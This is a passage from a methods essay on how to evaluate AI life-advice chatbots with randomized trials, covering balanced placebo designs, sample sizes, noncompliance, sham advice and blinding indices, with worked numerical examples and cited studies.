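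The evaluator should therefore compare the AI with a program that says "make the change" to everyone, which Levitt's results suggest would be a strong competitor. The two differ only for users whom the AI would tell to stay:

The AI's advantage equals the share of users it would tell to stay, multiplied by how much better those users fare when the coin toss comes up "stay" than when it comes up "change".

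In the example, those users fare three points worse when the coin flip comes out "stay", so the AI's advantage over telling everyone to make the change is negative, at 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6 points.

This test needs a lot of people, because most of them ignore the coin. Suppose that staying is better by ten points for users whom the AI would tell to stay, and that scores have a standard deviation of 20. If the coin changes the decisions of 11 users in 100, as it did for Levitt's important questions, the two coin groups will differ by only 1.1 points. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 5,200 users per group, all of whom the AI would tell to stay. If the AI gives that advice to one user in five, the evaluator has to recruit about 52,000 undecided people. For less important decisions, Levitt's coin changed what 36 people in 100 did. That would reduce the total to about 4,800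 if the right choice mattered as much, but it probably matters less for decisions such as whether to join a gym.

More people would follow the coin's choice if the evaluator presented it as the AI's advice, much as the dating site OkCupid once showed some users altered match scores. But this would deceive users, and it would make the assumption behind Levitt's calculation much harder to defend. A user who thinks an AI has understood her and told her to stay may feel better about her job whether or not staying was the right choice.

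## Separating the effect of the advice from the effect of believing in it

To find out whether users benefit from the advice itself or from thinking that an AI understood them, an evaluator has to vary what users receive separately from what they believe they are receiving. Medical researchers do this with a balanced placebo design, in which two groups get a drug and two get a placebo. The researchers tell one group in each pair that it is getting the drug and the other that it is getting the placebo, which means deceiving two of the four groups.

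*Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (Miller, 1995) credits the design to a 1973 experiment by Marlatt, Demming and Reid, although drug researchers had proposed the same four groups in the early 1960s. Most experts in 1973 thought alcohol set off a physical reaction that made alcoholics lose control of their drinking. Marlatt's team asked alcoholics and social drinkers to compare three drinks by taste, and secretly measured how much they drank. The amount depended on whether people believed the drinks contained alcohol, not on whether they did. In dozens of later studies, belief also accounted for much of alcohol's apparent effect on aggression, anxiety and sexual arousal, while alcohol itself caused most of the impairment in coordination and memory. Belief in AI advice might likewise affect some outcomes, such as mood, much more than others.

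To use the design for AI life advice, the evaluator collects every user's details and has the AI write advice for each of them. The evaluator then randomly decides whether each user gets their own advice or another user's, and whether they are told it is tailored to them or generic. If users heard the label before giving their details, it could change what they tell the chatbot, and so the advice itself.

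### Content, belief and their interaction

Let Y(content, belief) be the average outcome for users who get a text with the given content (real or sham) and hold the given belief about it (that it is tailored or generic). The following invented averages are for well-being on a scale from 0 to 10, some months after the advice.

| | Told "generic" | Told "tailored" | Gain from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
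| Sham advice | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Real advice | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Gain from the content | 0.1 | 0.3 | |

The content effect is the average gain from replacing sham advice with real advice while the label stays the same:

content effect = ½ × {[Y(real, generic) − Y(sham, generic)] + [Y(real, tailored) − Y(sham, tailored)]} = ½ × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2.

The belief effect is the average gain from changing the label while the text stays the same:

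belief effect = ½ × {[Y(sham, tailored) − Y(sham, generic)] + [Y(real, tailored) − Y(real, generic)]} = ½ × (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.6.

The interaction is the extra benefit of the content when users believe in it:

interaction = [Y(real, tailored) − Y(sham, tailored)] − [Y(real, generic) − Y(sham, generic)] = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

An open comparison gives one group tailored advice and another generic advice, and tells each group which kind it is getting. It therefore compares 6.8 with 6.0, and the 0.8-point gain is the sum of the content effect and the belief effect. Measured from the group that had neither tailored advice nor the tailored label, the gain consists of 0.1 from the content alone, 0.5 from the label alone and 0.2 from their interaction. A company that credited the whole gain to its chatbot's knowledge of users would overstate the content effect by a factor of four.

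An interaction like this can arise if believing in the advice makes people more likely to follow it. Suppose that hearing "this was written for you" makes people more hopeful, which adds 0.5 points whatever the text contains. Following the real advice adds another point, and following sham advice adds nothing. If 10% of users follow advice they think is generic and 30% follow advice they think is tailored, the real advice adds an average of 0.1 points in the first case and 0.3 in the second, even though its content is equally good in both.

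Ordinary placebo-controlled trials assume that a treatment's effect doesn't depend on whether people believe they are getting it. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains that if this assumption is wrong, subtracting the placebo group's result will over- or underestimate the drug's effect.

Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016), in *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation*, looked for an interaction in 480 healthy volunteers, using hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness. One group took the drug on two days, and was told once that it was the drug and once that it was a placebo. Another group took a placebo on both days and was told the same two things. The volunteers rated their drowsiness from 0 to 100 for seven hours. On average, the drug alone added about 8 points and belief alone about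 6, but the two together added 20, which leaves about 6 for the interaction (95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 12). In their main test, the researchers compared the effect of belief with and without the drug, and found a difference of 5 points (1 to 9). This is fairly good evidence of an interaction, but the size of the interaction is very uncertain.

A third group took the drug once and the placebo once, knowing only that each capsule had a 50% chance of being the drug, as in an ordinary blinded trial. In this group, the drug added about 10 points. Hammami and colleagues conclude that such trials may exaggerate the effects of drugs. The gap between 10 and 8 could easily be due to chance, though an interaction would produce a gap in that direction because people in the third group half believed they were taking the drug.

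Their results also suggest that the effect of belief grows roughly in proportion to how likely people think it is that they are getting the real treatment. If that holds for advice, a blinded trial in which every user knows there is a 50% chance of getting sham advice would find a content effect of 0.2, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.3 and the same as in the balanced design. An evaluator who wants only the content effect can therefore run the blinded trial without lying to anyone. The two extra groups are useful if the evaluator also wants to know the belief effect or the interaction.

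### OkCupid's false compatibility scores

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid announced that it had run something close to a balanced placebo experiment on its users. The site shows pairs of users a "match percentage" based on their answers to questions. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, OkCupid co-founder Rudder (2014) explains that this score predicted which pairs would get along, but that the company worried it might work only because people believed it. OkCupid therefore told some pairs with a true score of 30% that they were a 90% match, and later told some good matches that they were bad. According to the sociologist Lisa Wade, in the full test, pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90% saw a random score that was wrong two thirds of the time.

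The outcome was whether a first message led to an exchange of at least four messages. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014) gives the results for the highest and lowest scores:

| | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True match 30% | 10% | 17% |
| True match 90% | 16% | 20% |

On average, a high displayed score raised the conversation rate by 5.5 percentage points, and a high true score raised it by 4.5 points. The interaction was −3 points because a high displayed score helped bad matches more than good ones. Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". That is a fair description of the rates for bad matches shown a high score (17%) and good matches shown a low one (16%). But good matches shown a high score did best, so the score also contained real information.

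Rudder gave no sample sizes, so these figures are hard to interpret. With 1,000 pairs in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for the belief effect would be about 3 to 8 points, but the interval for the interaction would include zero. With 100 pairs in each group, even the belief effect could be due to chance.

Exchanging four messages is also a weak measure of a good match. It doesn't show that two people met or liked each other, and a false score might get them talking without making a first date go any better. Rudder wrote that exchanges of contact details seemed to follow the same pattern, but those data were noisier.

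Counting only pairs in which someone sent a first message creates a further problem. Malysz (2016) reports in *OKCupid* that users sent a first message to 14.2% of their bad matches when they saw the true score and to 16.9% when they saw a false score of 90%, so the two sets of conversations began with different people. Multiplying each figure by the corresponding conversation rate gives about 1.4 conversations per 100 bad matches shown with the true score and 2.9 per 100 shown with the false one. This comparison includes every pair that saw a score, so it measures the score's whole effect.

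### False genetic results

OkCupid measured behavior that takes very little effort. *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2018) provides better evidence that what people hear about themselves can change more than their opinions. Turnwald and colleagues tested volunteers' genes, then randomly told them that they had either a high-risk or a protective variant, regardless of their actual result. One experiment, with 116 people, concerned a gene linked to exercise capacity, and the other, with 107, concerned a gene linked to feeling full after eating.

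People's bodies and behavior shifted toward the result they had heard. In the exercise experiment, the result, whether true or false, changed how long they could run, how hard the exercise felt and how their heart and lungs responded. In the food experiment, it changed how full people felt and physical measures of fullness. Some of these effects were larger than the differences associated with people's actual genes.

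That last comparison is less striking than it sounds because a single common gene variant usually makes little difference to a complex trait, so even a small belief effect could be larger. The researchers also couldn't assign genes at random, so people with different variants may have differed in other ways. And groups of this size are too small to measure an interaction well. The evidence for the belief effect itself is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned the results participants received.

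Turnwald's volunteers were more like users of AI life advice than were the people who solved puzzles with a sham AI, because the volunteers had heard something personal from a source they had reason to trust. Their measured performance also changed, which mostly didn't happen in the sham-AI experiments. But each volunteer faced a relevant task soon after hearing the result, whereas a chatbot may tell someone she is a natural leader months before she has a chance to lead.

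### Experiments with written advice

Several researchers have varied both who wrote a piece of advice and who raters were told wrote it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate texts advising a friend facing a breakup, half written by humans and half by GPT-4. They told some raters that humans wrote all the texts, told others that an AI did, and told the rest nothing. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's texts scored 4.02 for overall quality and the human texts 3.58. Changing the label from "AI" to "human" raised the score by 0.22 for GPT-4's texts and 0.12 for human texts, but the effect of the label was not significant at the researchers' 1% threshold.

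So the content had a larger effect than the label, the reverse of the invented example. But the researchers chose the 50 texts of each kind that sounded most human, including GPT-4 texts written under instructions to seem human, so the texts may not be typical of either source. More importantly, the raters judged advice for an imaginary friend. Their scores measure how good the advice seemed, whereas a trial of life advice has to measure what happens to people who receive it.

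The label mattered more in an experiment on financial advice. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the same AI advice scored 0.42 standard deviations higher, both for quality and for how well it fit the reader's situation, when it carried a non-AI label than when it had none. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a way to extend the balanced design to more than two sources. Some participants saw AI, expert and online-community advice with the right labels, some saw it without labels, and others saw it with wrong labels, rotated so that each style of advice appeared under both of the wrong sources.

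Research on smoking comes closer to testing whether advice works better when people think it is personal. Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, gave smokers personalized or standard booklets about quitting, and separately raised some smokers' expectations of the booklets. Personalization and higher expectations each improved smokers' opinions of the booklets and their readiness to quit, but Webb reports that only personalization improved their actual progress toward quitting. A later study, *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment*, describes this line of research as showing that raised expectations can also promote behavior change, so Webb's result isn't enough to conclude that belief affected only smokers' intentions.

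In Webb's design, a smoker who sees details about herself in a booklet can also tell that it is personal, whatever anyone says. Some of the benefit of personalization may therefore have come from belief. Any test of AI advice will share this weakness.

Researchers can save money by running only half of the design. In *Optimizing Tailored Communications*, everyone received a tailored health report, and the researchers told half of them, chosen at random, that it was standard. In the invented example, this would measure the 0.7-point effect of belief among people with real advice. The sham-AI experiments ran the other half, in which nobody got real help. That half would measure the 0.5-point effect of belief among people without real advice. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* calls it the most common design in current placebo research. Neither half alone can show whether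 the content works, or whether it works better when people believe in it.

### How many people the design needs

For a comparison between two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the total number of people is roughly

N = 31.4 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)².

In the invented example, suppose well-being scores have a standard deviation of 2. The balanced design uses all four groups to estimate both the content effect and the belief effect, so the formula applies to each. The interaction requires four times as many people as a content effect of the same size, because it is the difference between two content effects, each measured in only half the sample.

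| What the evaluator wants to detect | Size | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Open comparison | 0.8 | about 200 |
| Belief effect | 0.6 | about 350 |
| Content effect | 0.2 | about 3,100 |
| Interaction | 0.2 | about 12,600 |

A company can therefore show with 200 users that its service "works", but it needs more than 15 times as many to show that the content of its advice contributes anything. The required sample size rises steeply as effects shrink, and detecting an interaction of 0.1 would require about 50,000 people.

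An evaluator who ignores this may conclude from a well-run trial that belief matters and content doesn't, even though both effects are real. With 400 people, the trial in the example would probably detect the belief effect but would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the content effect. The evaluator should report the confidence interval for the content effect, which would be about 0.8 points wide, so that readers can see how uncertain the estimate is. Small samples have been a problem in medicine too. *Effects of Ginger and Expectations on Symptoms of Nausea* acknowledges that its balanced placebo experiment could detect only large effects.

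The evaluator can reduce the number of participants needed. If the main question is whether the content helps people who believe in it, as most users of a commercial chatbot presumably do, the two groups told that their advice was tailored are enough. Detecting the difference of 0.3 between them requires about 1,400 people. Measuring well-being before the advice also helps, because the evaluator can then adjust for existing differences. If earlier and later scores correlate at 0.465, as happiness did in Levitt's coin-toss study, the number needed to detect the content effect falls from about 3,100 to 2,500.

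Each of Hammami's volunteers took two capsules, three days apart, which provided more information per person. This design works for a drug that wears off, but not for advice about whether to leave a job, because a person can't make that decision again with no memory of the first time.

### Users who ignore the advice

Many users won't follow the advice, and leaving them out can bias the comparison between real and sham advice. Followers differ from other users in ways that affect how well their lives go, and real and sham advice can attract different followers.

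Suppose that half of all users have plenty of support from family and friends and will score 8 for well-being next year, while the other half have little and will score 5. The advice doesn't change anyone's score. Because the real advice takes account of users' circumstances, 80% of the well-supported users manage to follow it, compared with 40% of the others. Sham advice is followed by 40% of each half. The average score among followers is then 7.0 for real advice and 6.5 for sham advice, so comparing only followers would suggest that the real advice had a benefit of half a point. Comparing all users correctly shows no benefit, because the average is 6.5 with either kind of advice.

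Excluding people who don't remember or believe the label can cause the same problem. Festor and colleagues started with 931 people and dropped 288 who couldn't recall what the instructions had said about the source. That left 218 people who were told the source was human, 268 who were told it was AI, and 155 who were told nothing about it. If the three groups started out about equal, roughly 70%, 86% and 50% of them remained. The remaining people in each group may have differed in attentiveness or in their existing views of AI, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison of the labels.

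Levitt's correction keeps everyone in the analysis and divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in how many people acted. Its main assumption, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction, is that the advice affects people only through what they do. Life advice can easily violate this assumption. For example, a chatbot that lists everything wrong with a woman's marriage can make her unhappier even if she does nothing.

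In the invented example, following the real advice was worth 1 point. The open comparison found a total gain of 0.8, and 30% of users followed the real advice. If nobody in the comparison group happened to do the same thing, the correction gives 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7 points. The general formula shows where the error comes from:

corrected estimate = benefit of following the advice + (effect of being advised on everyone ÷ extra share of people who follow it).

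Here that is 1 + 0.5 ÷ 0.3. The hope that everyone felt has ended up in the estimate for the few who acted.

The balanced design removes this error if the evaluator compares people with the same label. Among users told "tailored", the difference between real and sham advice is 0.3, and 0.3 ÷ 0.3 gives the correct answer of 1. But reading the real text may still affect users directly, whether or not they follow the advice. If an accurate description of her situation comforts a reader by 0.1 points more than somebody else's description would, the estimate rises to 1.3. If it makes her 0.3 points unhappier, the estimate falls to zero, and following the advice appears useless.

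One partial check is to look at users who couldn't have acted on the advice, such as people whose job offer fell through before they read it. If the advice still changed their well-being, it must have done so other than through the decision. Finding no change wouldn't prove that advice works only through the decision, because people may not respond to advice about an offer that no longer exists. The safest main result to report is the effect on everyone who received the advice, along with the proportion who followed it.

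### Users who don't believe the label

All of this assumes that people believe what the evaluator tells them. In Hammami's study, the researchers later reached 129 people from the two groups that had heard definite statements about their capsules. Of these, 118 (91%) had believed the statement when they took the capsule, and 102 (79%) never doubted it. A false statement about advice is easier to detect than one about a capsule, since a phrase such as "your brother's wedding" can show whether the advice was written for the person reading it.

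It might seem that disbelief would only blur the results, but it also makes the content look better than it is. Suppose a share s of the users in each misled group see through the label. People with sham advice labeled "tailored" realize that it isn't about them and lose the benefit of believing that it is. People with real advice labeled "generic" realize that it is about them and gain that benefit. The evaluator then measures

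belief effect = (1 − s) × true belief effect

content effect = true content effect + s × true belief effect.

With the invented numbers and s = 0.3, the measured belief effect falls from 0.6 to 0.42, and the measured content effect rises from 0.2 to 0.38, almost twice its true value. Even content that did nothing would appear to add 0.18 points. An evaluator therefore has to check what users believed. Dropping those who saw through the label doesn't fix the problem, because they aren't a random sample.

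Removing every detail that would identify the user makes both labels more plausible, but it may also remove what made the real advice useful. If the evaluator then finds a small content effect, it applies to the edited advice, and the original might have done better.

Even when users believe a label, it can change several things at once. Someone told that a text is tailored may trust it more, but may also read it more carefully, and the careful reading could produce the benefit. Webb found that raised expectations affected how smokers processed the booklets as well as what they thought of them. The belief effect includes all such consequences of the label. It also applies only to the label tested, so a trial comparing "tailored" with "generic" labels doesn't show what would happen if users believed that the adviser was human.

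### Misleading people about their own lives

In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005), Miller, Wendler and Swartzman argue that the balanced design is ethically different from an ordinary placebo trial. Participants in an ordinary trial know they may get a placebo, and the researchers only withhold which one they got. In the balanced design, the researchers lie to half the participants. Miller and colleagues found no trial that had used it on patients, as opposed to healthy volunteers, and suspected that ethical concerns were the reason.

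One proposal is "authorized deception", in which people learn before they agree to take part that researchers will misdescribe some aspects of the study and explain them afterwards. This warning could make participants suspicious, so that more of them realize the label is false. Martin and Katz offer some reassurance in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, where they found that such a warning didn't change the size of the placebo effect on pain produced in a laboratory. But their participants, unlike people reading advice, had no text to examine for signs of deception.

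This design can also do more lasting harm with life advice. OkCupid told users their true scores when its experiment ended, and a capsule of hydroxyzine wears off within about a day. If a woman leaves her husband because of advice that an evaluator falsely said was about her marriage, an explanation six months later won't repair the damage. An evaluator should use this design only for decisions that people can easily reverse, or for advice about how to approach a decision, and should exclude anyone for whom a stranger's advice could be dangerous.

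An evaluator can vary belief without lying by telling one set of users that their text has a 90% chance of being tailored to them and another set that it has a 10% chance, then handing out real and sham advice in those proportions. Comparing the two sets still shows the effect of belief, but few people in each set get the less likely kind of text. If the effect of belief is proportional to the stated chance, detecting the example's belief effect would take about 1,500 people instead of 350, and detecting the content effect would take about 8,700 instead of 3,100.

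## Building sham advice and checking that users stay blind

An evaluator who uses advice written for somebody else as the sham has to edit it carefully so that users don't notice, and then check what they believed. But this swapped advice isn't the right comparison for every trial, so the evaluator should consider the alternatives first.

### What each comparison leaves in

Anything that both groups receive can't explain a difference between them. The possible comparison groups therefore differ in what they rule out.

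| Comparison group gets | What both groups have in common | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| A place on a waiting list | Passing time and the same questionnaires | Anything about the service, including belief in it, and any harm from waiting |
| Unrelated chat, for example about hobbies | Time spent with a chatbot | Any advice on the problem, or the belief that it will help |
| Generic advice | Sensible suggestions about the problem | Knowledge of the user, or the belief that the text is personal |
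| Swapped advice | Text that seems personal | Knowledge of the user, if nobody can tell the texts apart |
| Advice from a weaker model | Advice based on the user's own details | Better judgment, or more persuasive wording |
| A randomly chosen recommendation | A personal conversation that argues for a definite choice | Skill in choosing what to recommend |

A weaker model is a poor sham on its own, because if its users do as well as the stronger model's, both models may be helpful or both may be useless. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with a third group that only filled in questionnaires. After three weeks, depression scores were 0.47 standard deviations lower with the therapy chatbot than in the third group, and 0.44 lower with ChatGPT. With 44 and 60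 users, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the chatbots. The researchers needed the third group to tell whether either chatbot had helped. They still can't separate the effect of the chatbots' content from the effect of users' belief, because everyone knew which group they were in.

### Why waiting lists inflate effects

The researchers also promised Kuta's third group access to the therapy chatbot after the trial, and asked its members not to use any chatbot for psychological help in the meantime. That made the group a kind of waiting list, and people on waiting lists tend to improve less than people left to their usual arrangements.

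*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) combined 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy beat waiting lists by 0.95 standard deviations but usual care by only 0.63. People on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations during the trials, compared with 0.64 for those in usual care. The therapy groups improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, so most of the extra benefit seems to come from the waiting groups doing worse. The two kinds of trial also differed in things like how they recruited people, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences. Some of the gap may be due to real help from usual care rather than harm from waiting.

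It is less certain why waiting might hold people back. They may put off changing until their treatment starts. *The Other Side of the Coin* describes a related argument, that people give up their own ways of coping while they wait for something better. This could matter even more for decisions than for depression. An employee who expects a session with an AI adviser in three months has good reason to put off deciding until then. If the outcome is whether people have resolved their dilemma, the waiting list will produce much of the difference between groups.

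Waiting doesn't always have this effect. *The challenge of control groups in dietary research* cites trials in which people waiting for diet advice lost weight or reported fewer symptoms, perhaps because they had started to prepare. To learn what would happen without the service, an evaluator should ask the comparison group to carry on as usual, and should pay them for their time instead of promising them the chatbot later.

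### Giving people something to do isn't enough

A comparison group that is kept equally busy can still expect less improvement than the treatment group. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013), by Walter Boot, Daniel Simons and two colleagues, makes this argument using studies in which people who trained on action video games improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who played *Tetris* or *The Sims*. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* describes the researchers' two surveys of 200 people each. Each person watched a short video of one game, then saw the tests and said whether playing that game would improve their scores. People expected the action game to help more on the same tests where the training studies had found an advantage.

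The surveys don't prove that expectations caused the improvements. People may just be good at guessing which game exercises which skill. But the training studies couldn't distinguish between these explanations, even though all participants played for the same amount of time.

The same method can also show whether a comparison group is likely to expect as much benefit as the treatment group. *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?* (Stothart, Simons and colleagues, 2014) described either a walking program or a stretching program to people online and asked how much it would improve performance on three mental tasks. The 171 people whose answers met the researchers' strict criteria expected similar gains from the two programs, if anything slightly more from stretching. It would therefore be hard to attribute greater gains from walking to expectations, though reading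 about a program for a minute may not produce the same hopes as following it for six months. Each participant cost 25 cents, so an evaluator can afford to test several versions of sham advice this way before starting a trial.

### Making swapped advice credible

Diet researchers have already had to design sham personal advice that looks real. Singh, Chey and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel, IBS-Specific IgG ELISA-Based Elimination Diet in Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, evaluated a blood test that supposedly identifies which foods a patient should avoid. They prepared a real and a sham diet for every patient. The sham diet removed the same number of foods as the real one, but chose foods the patient had tested negative for. The patient ate these foods about as often as the ones removed in the real diet, and they came from the same food groups where possible. For example, a patient who tested positive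 for corn and walnuts might have to give up rice and almonds on the sham diet. The information sheets for the two diets looked alike, and a coordinator spent 15 to 30 minutes explaining the sheet in either case.

Over the last four weeks of the eight-week trial, 59.6% of patients on the real diet had a meaningful reduction in pain, compared with 42.1% on the sham diet. The trial did not reach its planned size, and Michigan Medicine's *Simple blood test for IBS-triggering foods shows promise in study* discloses that the test's maker funded it.

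A subtler problem is that patients on the real diet most often gave up eggs, cow's milk and wheat, while those on the sham diet most often gave up poultry, rice and goat cheese. Avoiding milk and wheat might help many people with irritable bowels, whatever their blood test results, so the real diet could have done better even if the test revealed nothing about individual patients. Giving each sham patient a list of foods to avoid that was based on another patient's blood test would have fixed this, because both groups would then have given up milk and wheat about equally often.

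Swapped advice has the same advantage for chatbots. If "make the change" is good advice for most undecided people, both groups benefit from it, and only the advice's fit to the individual can make their outcomes differ. An evaluator could prepare swapped advice as follows.

1. Recruit people who don't know the chatbot's habits, and advertise the trial as a study of written advice. Staudacher, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Design of Clinical Trials of Dietary Interventions*, recommend similar precautions for diets that patients may have read about.
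2. Collect everyone's details with the same questionnaire, and have the AI write advice for all of them before assigning anyone to a group.
3. Pair each user with someone of similar age who faces the same decision in similar family and financial circumstances. That person's text becomes the user's sham advice.
4. Remove identifying details and standardize the layout of every text, including the real ones, as in a matching test. Also make the tone equally warm. If one text says "you should definitely leave" and another "you might consider leaving", bring them to the same level of confidence.
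5. Pilot the texts on people outside the trial. Give some their own text and others a swapped one, then ask how likely it is that the text is about them and how much they expect it to help. Revise the editing rules until the answers are similar.
6. Ask two people who have read a user's details to check both of that user's texts for harm. If either text would be dangerous, exclude the user before assignment, so that the groups stay comparable.
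7. Assign users at random, and deliver both kinds of text on the same page after the same delay.

Close matching makes the sham more believable, but it also makes it more like the real thing. If the AI tells a share *a* of users to make a change and the rest to stay, a random swap reverses the recommendation for only

2 × *a* × (1 − *a*)

of them. With *a* = 0.8, that is 32%. Suppose the AI's own recommendation is worth five points more to each user than the opposite one, on a 100-point scale of life satisfaction, and everyone does what they read. Real advice will then beat swapped advice by only 0.32 × 5 = 1.6 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, detecting that takes about 4,900 users. Matching on circumstances reduces the difference further, because similar people tend to get similar recommendations.

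If everyone in the sham group received the opposite recommendation, the study would need fewer users, but 80% of the sham group would read "stay", compared with 20% of the real group. The AI would then look insightful if change happened to be good for most people.

### Live conversation

A fixed text is much easier to imitate than a conversation. A user will eventually type something like "But what about my mother's illness?", and a text written for someone else won't answer that. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) argue that a sham chatbot may have to match the real one's appearance, interactivity and duration. They say that trials often don't do this, for example when they compare an engaging chatbot with minimal educational material. Their paper is the plan for a review, so it doesn't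 yet show how common the problem is.

Some sham software leaves out personal conversation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* (2025) describes a placebo version of a mental health app that replaced the coaching with questionnaires and tests of attention and memory. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a commentary on a trial by MIT and OpenAI, argues that non-personal conversation with the chatbot is a better placebo than open-ended conversation, in which people could also discuss personal matters. Both are reasonable ways to test whether personal conversation adds anything, but they don't work as sham life advice because users who wanted help with a problem, such as a troubled marriage, would notice that they hadn't received any.

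The evaluator could forbid follow-up questions, but then the test wouldn't match how most people use chatbots. The evaluator could instead let a chatbot discuss the swapped text without seeing the user's questionnaire. That works only until the user mentions her own circumstances, because the chatbot then has the information that the sham was supposed to lack.

A randomly chosen recommendation avoids this problem. The chatbot can still use everything the user says, because only the choice between the options is random. To keep the two groups alike, the evaluator can split the work between two copies of the model. The first copy reads the user's details and picks "change" or "stay". A random draw then decides whether to keep that choice or replace it with a coin toss. The second copy receives only the user's details and the resulting recommendation, and argues for it in the conversation with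 no indication of whether it came from the first copy or the coin toss.

The second copy may still argue less firmly for a recommendation that fits the user badly, or abandon it when she objects. Readers who don't know which group each conversation came from should rate how strongly it supports its recommendation. If the real conversations are more forceful, part of their advantage may come from persuasion. Since a coin toss picks the AI's real recommendation half the time, this comparison also needs more users than one in which every sham recommendation differs from the real one.

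### How blinding breaks

Failed blinding has been studied most in trials of psychedelic drugs, where people usually notice when they have taken one. *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* (2026) reports a trial that compared psilocybin with niacin, a vitamin. A year later, 16 of 17 psilocybin patients and all 16 niacin patients who answered guessed their treatment correctly, with an average confidence of at least 9 out of 10. According to *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* (2026), a review of 112 randomized psychedelic trials found that fewer than a third had checked whether blinding worked.

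Smaller doses are harder to recognize. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception* (2026), participants took a placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD and 20 micrograms of LSD in separate sessions. They identified the 20-microgram dose 61% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, but couldn't reliably identify the 10-microgram dose. Their overall accuracy rose from 54% right after each session to 64% at the end of the study, when they could compare all three. Users of AI advice might likewise work out which version they have by comparing screenshots, so the evaluator should ask them not to share the advice they receive until the trial is over.

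Users can recognize sham advice by an error, such as a reference to a brother they don't have. This happens before the advice has had any effect, so the loss of belief can distort everything that follows. Users can also guess that they have real advice because it worked, but only after it has done some good.

Patients do use their results to guess which treatment they received. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* (2026), 26 patients correctly guessed that they were on placebo, and 20 of them gave lack of improvement as a reason, sometimes along with a lack of side effects. An evaluator who asks for guesses only at the end may therefore mistake a successful treatment for a failure of blinding. Suppose 50% of users improve with real advice and 30% with sham advice, and that everyone who improves guesses "real" and everyone else guesses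 "sham". The share guessing "real" will then be 20 percentage points higher in the real-advice group, even though no one identified the advice from its text.

Noticing which treatment one has doesn't necessarily bias the result either. *On the meaning of "plasticity" in neuroscience and mental health research* (2026) points out that patients' expectations before psychedelic therapy have been unusually poor predictors of how well they respond. That is a reason to measure expectations separately, but blinding still matters, because expectations before treatment differ from what people believe once they know what they have taken.

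### Measuring blinding with the Bang index

The Bang blinding index measures how far guesses within one group depart from an even split between right and wrong. The evaluator asks users whether they think they received real or sham advice, then calculates for each group

Bang index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ everyone in the group who answered, including "don't know".

It runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. Suppose each group has 100 users.

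| Group | Guess "real" | Guess "sham" | Don't know | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real advice | 60 | 15 | 25 | (60 − 15) ÷ 100 = +0.45 |
| Sham advice | 50 | 20 | 30 | (20 − 50) ÷ 100 = −0.30 |

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give ±0.2 or ±0.3 as the usual cutoffs for an acceptable index, but warn against relying on them. By those cutoffs, the real group looks unblinded. But both groups tend to think they had the real version, which is what an evaluator would hope for from a convincing sham.

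Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, therefore argue that blinding succeeds when both groups hold the same beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. They compare the share of each group that guesses "real". If the "don't know" answers are split equally, the shares in the example are 72.5% and 65%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. Adding the two Bang indices gives 0.15, which is the same difference doubled. The 95% confidence interval for this sum runs from about −0.06 to 0.36, so 200 users aren't enough to rule out a moderate failure of blinding.

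Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, an acupuncture trial. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for a Bang index of 1, but 19 of the 21 sham patients also thought they had the real treatment, so the groups' beliefs were similar. By contrast, for a fertility procedure, the figures in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (2026) give indices of +0.51 for the real procedure and +0.23 for the sham. Clearly positive indices in both groups mean that people can tell the real treatment from the sham.

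"Don't know" can mean different things depending on how researchers ask. Petroff and colleagues found that 29% of patients at one site in a heart trial gave this answer, compared with 72% at another. They would remove the option, but people who dislike guessing may then skip the question. Evaluators could avoid both problems by asking users for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the advice was based on their own details, and then comparing the groups' averages.

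Petroff and colleagues recommend asking participants to guess their group before the treatment has had time to work. For written advice, that means soon after users have read it. The evaluator can ask again at the end and have users explain their guesses, to learn whether they later noticed an error or heard something from another participant.

### Measuring credibility and expectancy

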